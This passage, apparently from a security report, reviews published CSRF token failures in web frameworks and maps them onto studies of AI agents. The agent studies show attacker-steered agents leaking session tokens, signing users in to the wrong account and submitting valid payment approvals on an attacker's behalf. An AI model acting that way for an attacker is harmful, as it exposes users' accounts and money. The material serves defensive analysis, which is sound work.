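People who receive many approval requests may start to accept them without reading, which is called *approval fatigue*. At the rates Zverev and colleagues measured in tests of agent defenses, someone who completed ten tasks a day would get about 18 requests from SPIDES and two from SOPGuard. The tests involved no real users, so they are only indirect evidence of fatigue.

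Combining payments into one request doesn't necessarily make them easier to check. Someone who asked the EBA about dynamic linking pointed out that a batch file might contain thousands of different account numbers. One authentication code can cover all of them, but no customer will compare thousands of numbers on a phone.

The exemptions in European law and AP2's open mandates reduce the number of requests by letting some payments proceed without a new approval. This is reasonable for small or recurring payments to payees the user already knows, if the bank enforces a limit on the total. The bank could then require an exact approval for a new payee, a changed account number or an unusually large amount, much as Chrome asks for confirmation only for some actions. The agent could pay the user's usual phone bill without asking, but the first payment to the account number in Dana's message would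 require the user's approval.

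## Published failures of CSRF tokens and which recur with agents

An approval tied to one payment protects the customer only if developers build it correctly. CSRF tokens are a simpler check, and since 2008 researchers have documented many ways developers get them wrong. Most of these mistakes have a standard fix, and several have counterparts in tests of AI agents. The failure is different when a steered agent submits a valid token, because the token works as designed.

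### Three studies of token defenses

In 2008, Barth and colleagues gave examples of the mistakes from three tools that add tokens to existing sites (NoForge, CSRFx and CSRFGuard) and from the defenses of well-known sites such as Facebook. They didn't count how often developers made each mistake, since the paper's large measurement was of missing Referer headers.

Later researchers looked at *web frameworks*, the ready-made code on which developers build sites. A flaw in a framework can affect every site that uses it. For *Where We Stand (or Fall)*, published in 2021, Likaj, Khodayari and Pellegrino studied 44 popular frameworks in five programming languages. They read the relevant code by hand and built a small test site with each framework. They checked 25 frameworks against all 18 threats on their list and the other 19 against a subset, always with default settings.

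The study found 157 security risks in 37 frameworks. Of these, 80 were implementation mistakes, 37 were ways for a token to leak, 30 were ways for an attacker to replace a cookie, and 10 were weaknesses in how frameworks generate tokens. An attacker could exploit only 17 of the risks directly. The other 140 required particular circumstances, such as a developer choosing a weak key. Some of the entries are debatable. For example, the study counts it as a risk that 25 frameworks don't check tokens on GET requests, but Valsorda's procedure skips those requests on purpose.

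Squarcina, Adão and colleagues (2023), in *Cookie Crumbles*, tested 13 leading frameworks against a stronger attacker, who controls either another subdomain of the site or the victim's network connection. This threat is realistic for many sites, since earlier work by Squarcina and others found 887 of the top 50,000 with a subdomain that an outsider could take over. For the 2023 study, the researchers built a small application with each framework, containing a login form and one protected action, and automated the attacks. Nine frameworks had vulnerabilities that let an attacker interfere with a user's session. Twelve could store the CSRF secret in the user's session, the design that experts considered robust, and the researchers bypassed it in seven of them. They also bypassed the double-submit design in all six frameworks that offered it.

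### Tokens that leak

NoForge added the user's token to every link on a page, including links to other sites. Barth and colleagues point out that on a forum protected this way, anyone who posted a link to their own site would receive the token of each user who clicked it. Adding the token only to the forum's own links wouldn't have solved the problem, because the page's address could still contain the token, and the browser could send that address to other sites in the Referer header.

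The standard repair is to send the token in a hidden form field or a custom header, never in an address. Thirteen years later, 7 of the 39 frameworks with token defenses in the study by Likaj and colleagues still offered functions that put it in the address. Another framework, Play, leaked tokens through its module for sharing data between origins. If a developer turned the module on, its default configuration let any site read a signed-in user's pages, including the tokens in them. The repair is to let only trusted origins read such pages.

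An attacker can sometimes work out a token without seeing it. Fifteen frameworks kept one token for the whole session, which gives an attacker time to infer it from the sizes of compressed responses. Twelve compared tokens one character at a time and stopped at the first difference, so the response time could reveal how much of a guess was right. Both attacks need many requests, which a site may notice and block. Frameworks can prevent the first attack by changing how the token appears in each response, and the second by making every comparison take the same time.

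### Tokens not tied to a user or session

A token should be valid only for the user who received it. The double-submit design doesn't ensure this if an attacker can replace the cookie, and Likaj and colleagues found 15 frameworks exposed to this attack. Most of the C# frameworks avoided it by including a user identifier in the token. Ten frameworks asked the developer to supply a secret key for signing or encrypting tokens, but only Play checked the key's length. Every application created with CakePHP's command-line tool had the same default key, so the signature on its tokens didn't stop outsiders from producing valid ones.

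The bypass in *Cookie Crumbles* affected frameworks that did tie tokens to a session. A login form needs a token before the user has signed in, so the site gives each visitor a guest session and replaces it with a real session after login, as Barth and colleagues recommended in 2008. But several frameworks carried the guest session's CSRF secret over into the real session. If an attacker had made the victim's browser start from a guest session the attacker knew, the attacker's token was still valid after the victim signed in. Squarcina and colleagues call this token fixation.

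The mistake often arose in the interaction between two pieces of software that each seemed to work. In Flask, for example, the library that handles logins didn't clear other libraries' data, so the library that handles tokens kept using the existing secret. The 2021 study had judged Flask's protection secure. CodeIgniter created a new secret at login but also wrote it into the old guest session, where the attacker could still get a token derived from that secret.

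The fix is to create a new secret at login and keep it out of the old session. For the double-submit design, a site can start the cookie's name with `__Host-`, which tells the browser to accept the cookie only from the exact host that will receive it. In June 2022, the researchers found such cookies on only 133 origins among the top 100,000 sites, up from 77 a year earlier. The prefix doesn't suit a site that signs users in on one subdomain and needs the same cookie on another.

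### Login forms and other requests without a check

Developers often forget to protect the login form, because there is no session yet to tie a token to. NoForge checked tokens only for users who already had a session. Facebook used tokens on most of its site, but its login form relied on the Referer header and accepted requests without one, which made the check easy to evade. Google had added a token check to its login form, but when Barth and colleagues wrote, the check logged forged requests without rejecting them. A site can protect its login form by putting a token in a guest session, provided it changes the secret at login. Checking where the request came from is simpler, because it needs no session.

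NoForge rewrote pages as they left the server, so it didn't protect forms that scripts later created in the browser, which Gmail, Flickr and Digg all had. In the 2021 study, 16 of the 44 frameworks had no built-in defense, including Express, Flask and Spring, the most popular ones for JavaScript, Python and Java. Another 17 had one but left it off by default. Nine frameworks required developers to call the check separately for each kind of request, so forgetting one call left that action unprotected.

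In two of the most serious flaws, the token check ran incorrectly or not at all. CakePHP skipped the check if a request used a method name it didn't recognize. Vert.x-Web compared the token in the user's cookie with the copy in the session but never checked the token in the form. Since the browser sends the cookie automatically, a forged request passed even if the attacker supplied no token. Both flaws have since been fixed.

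The usual repair is to check every request that changes something, unless a developer explicitly exempts it. According to MDN, developers must still know every place where their site makes such requests and confirm that the framework's defense covers it. The frameworks' documentation often gave them little help. Likaj and colleagues scored it on six criteria, such as whether it explained the defense and included a code example. Only two frameworks met every criterion, and six didn't mention CSRF at all.

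The researchers also found that framework developers disagreed about whose job this was. Hapi and Masonite both left the token check off for requests that change data. Masonite changed its default, while Hapi's developers said they expected site developers to change the setting. Across all 157 reports, framework developers confirmed 55 risks and had patched 27 of them by the time of publication. They took no action on 43 reports, either because they didn't accept them or because they judged the impact low. The remaining reports were under review, unanswered, or concerned code that nobody maintained.

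### Tokens valid for every action or more than once

None of the 18 threats in the 2021 study covers tokens that are valid for every form, so the study doesn't show how many frameworks limited tokens to particular actions. The omission makes sense for ordinary CSRF, where the attacker has no token. A token that works on every form helps an attacker only once they have obtained it or influenced someone who holds it.

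Some frameworks can issue narrower tokens. Symfony, for example, lets developers use a separate secret for each kind of form. Squarcina and colleagues found that this limited token fixation but did not prevent it, because the attack still worked on any form whose token a guest could obtain. For a payment, a stronger fix is an approval that covers the payee and the amount.

Reuse also becomes a problem only after a token has leaked. Likaj and colleagues report in their results that six of the 39 frameworks with token defenses issued a new token for each request and canceled it after use, although the paper's introduction gives the number as one. Thirty offered no such protection, and the other three had gaps. Vert.x-Web and Vaadin issued a new token only when the user refreshed the page, and Slim kept old tokens until its storage filled up. Several frameworks attached a timestamp that could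 have limited reuse, but none checked it for that purpose. The fix is to accept each token only once, as the bank does with the number *n* in the keyed payment code.

### Repairs to the frameworks since then

Most of the frameworks with token fixation had at least a partial fix by the time *Cookie Crumbles* appeared in August 2023. Passport, the login library Express uses, began clearing old session data at login in version 0.6.0. Fastify and Symfony made similar changes. CodeIgniter's login library began deleting guest sessions at login and stopped supporting double-submit. Sails and Tornado added the `__Host-` prefix only as an option. Koa was still vulnerable, and a proposed change to Flask's login library was awaiting approval.

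Since then, several frameworks have begun to replace the token with a check on Sec-Fetch-Site. In December 2025, Ruby on Rails (2025) announced that new applications built with version 8.2 would by default check only this header and reject requests without a valid one. Developers who need to support old browsers can choose a setting that uses the token when the header is absent. Version 8.2 was apparently still in development in mid-November 2026, when Ruby on Rails (2026) said a tool would be part of it.

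Laravel 13 also checks the header, according to Laravel's *Upgrade Guide*. By default, though, a request that fails this check can still pass with a valid token. This keeps existing sites working but may also leave a leaked token useful to an attacker.

A site that checks only the header avoids the failures specific to tokens, and its login form needs no separate treatment. Willison (2026), in *datasette PR #2689*, calls tokens "something of a pain", partly because developers must turn off the token check for programs that legitimately send requests from outside a browser. But the header check doesn't help with requests that a site exempts or with GET requests that change something.

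Roda, a Ruby toolkit for building sites, offers both token and header checks. Its developers describe the header check as weaker and warn that it has gaps with older browsers and plain HTTP.

### Which failures agent studies have observed

The table lists each cause, its standard fix, and the closest result from among six agent studies. The studies are by Malla and Siby, Debi and colleagues, Trail of Bits, Mellafe Zuvic, Hossen, and Shapira and colleagues.

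| Cause | Standard repair | Observed with agents? |
|---|---|---|
| The token leaks | Keep it out of addresses and stop other sites from reading it | Yes. Malla and Siby's agents uploaded CSRF tokens along with other session secrets |
| The token isn't tied to a user or session | Compute it from the session and change the secret at login | In part. Debi and colleagues' shopping system accepted a user's claim to be someone else |
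| The login request has no protection | Use a token in a guest session, or check the request's origin | Yes. Trail of Bits' agent silently signed the user in to another account |
| Some requests have no check | Check every request that changes something by default | Yes, in code. Mellafe Zuvic found three agent packages that didn't check by default whether the values in a tool call were authorized |
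| The token is valid for every action | Tie the approval to one action and its parameters | Yes. One of Hossen's agents approved access for the wrong account |
| The token works more than once | Accept it only once | No. Hossen's agents repeated requests, but only after the gate had rejected them |
| A legitimate holder submits it under someone else's influence | None within the token | Yes. Hossen's agents and one of Shapira and colleagues' agents did this |

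Leaks are the closest match, because the uploaded file contained an actual CSRF token. The other rows compare failures with the same cause but a different mechanism. Debi and colleagues' system failed to confirm who was making a request. Tying a token to a user serves that purpose, but this failure involved no token. Trail of Bits' agent used an emailed link instead of the login form. The gate rejected the wrong approval from Hossen's agent, but a service that accepted any approval from a signed-in user would have accepted it.

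Researchers have also found agent frameworks in which a person's approval became attached to the wrong operation.

These studies show that most of the old causes have counterparts in agent systems, but not how common those counterparts are. Malla and Siby's leak rates can't be compared with the counts for web frameworks, because those counts describe flaws in code, not how often an attack succeeds.

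### A valid token from a steered agent

Better implementation can repair every cause in the table except the last. A proof in *Cookie Crumbles* helps explain why. To confirm that changing the secret at login prevents token fixation, Squarcina and colleagues modeled the seven affected frameworks in ProVerif, a program that checks security protocols. They gave the attacker the power to overwrite any cookie from another subdomain. The property they wanted to prove was, in simplified form,

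accepted(*c*, *t*) ⇒ submitted(*b*, *t*)

Here *accepted* means that the server carried out an action after checking the token *t* in a session with the cookie *c*. *Submitted* means that an honest user had already submitted a form containing *t* in the browser *b*. The statement therefore means that the server carries out a protected action only if an honest user submitted the form.

ProVerif found counterexamples in the original designs. It then proved the property for designs that change the CSRF secret at login and, for Express, Fastify and Sails, also replace the session identifier. The repaired token therefore prevents CSRF, even against an attacker with considerable control over cookies.

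The model does not include AI agents. It assumes that the user chose to submit any form that comes from their browser with the right token. An agent steered by an attacker violates this assumption, yet every step of the check passes. If the agent's submission of the transfer form counts as the user's own, the property still holds even though the bank pays the attacker.

Likaj and colleagues divide CSRF defenses into four groups, according to the feature of the attack that each one removes:

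- The request comes from another origin, so a site can check its source.
- The attacker can guess everything in the request except the cookie, so a site can add a token.
- The browser attaches cookies automatically, so a site or browser can restrict them.
- The site can't tell whether the user intended the request, so it can ask the user to take an extra step.

Removing any one of these features is enough to stop an ordinary forged request. When a steered agent pays from the bank's own page, the request passes the first three kinds of defense, and the only remaining question is whether the user intended the payment.

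The defenses in that last group include re-entering a password, typing a one-time code, solving a CAPTCHA, and using a separate browser for sensitive sites. None of the frameworks in the 2021 study supplied any of these as its CSRF defense, probably because they are harder to provide as general-purpose code. A framework can add a random token to any form, but its developers can't know in advance which forms will make payments or what a customer will need to see before approving one.
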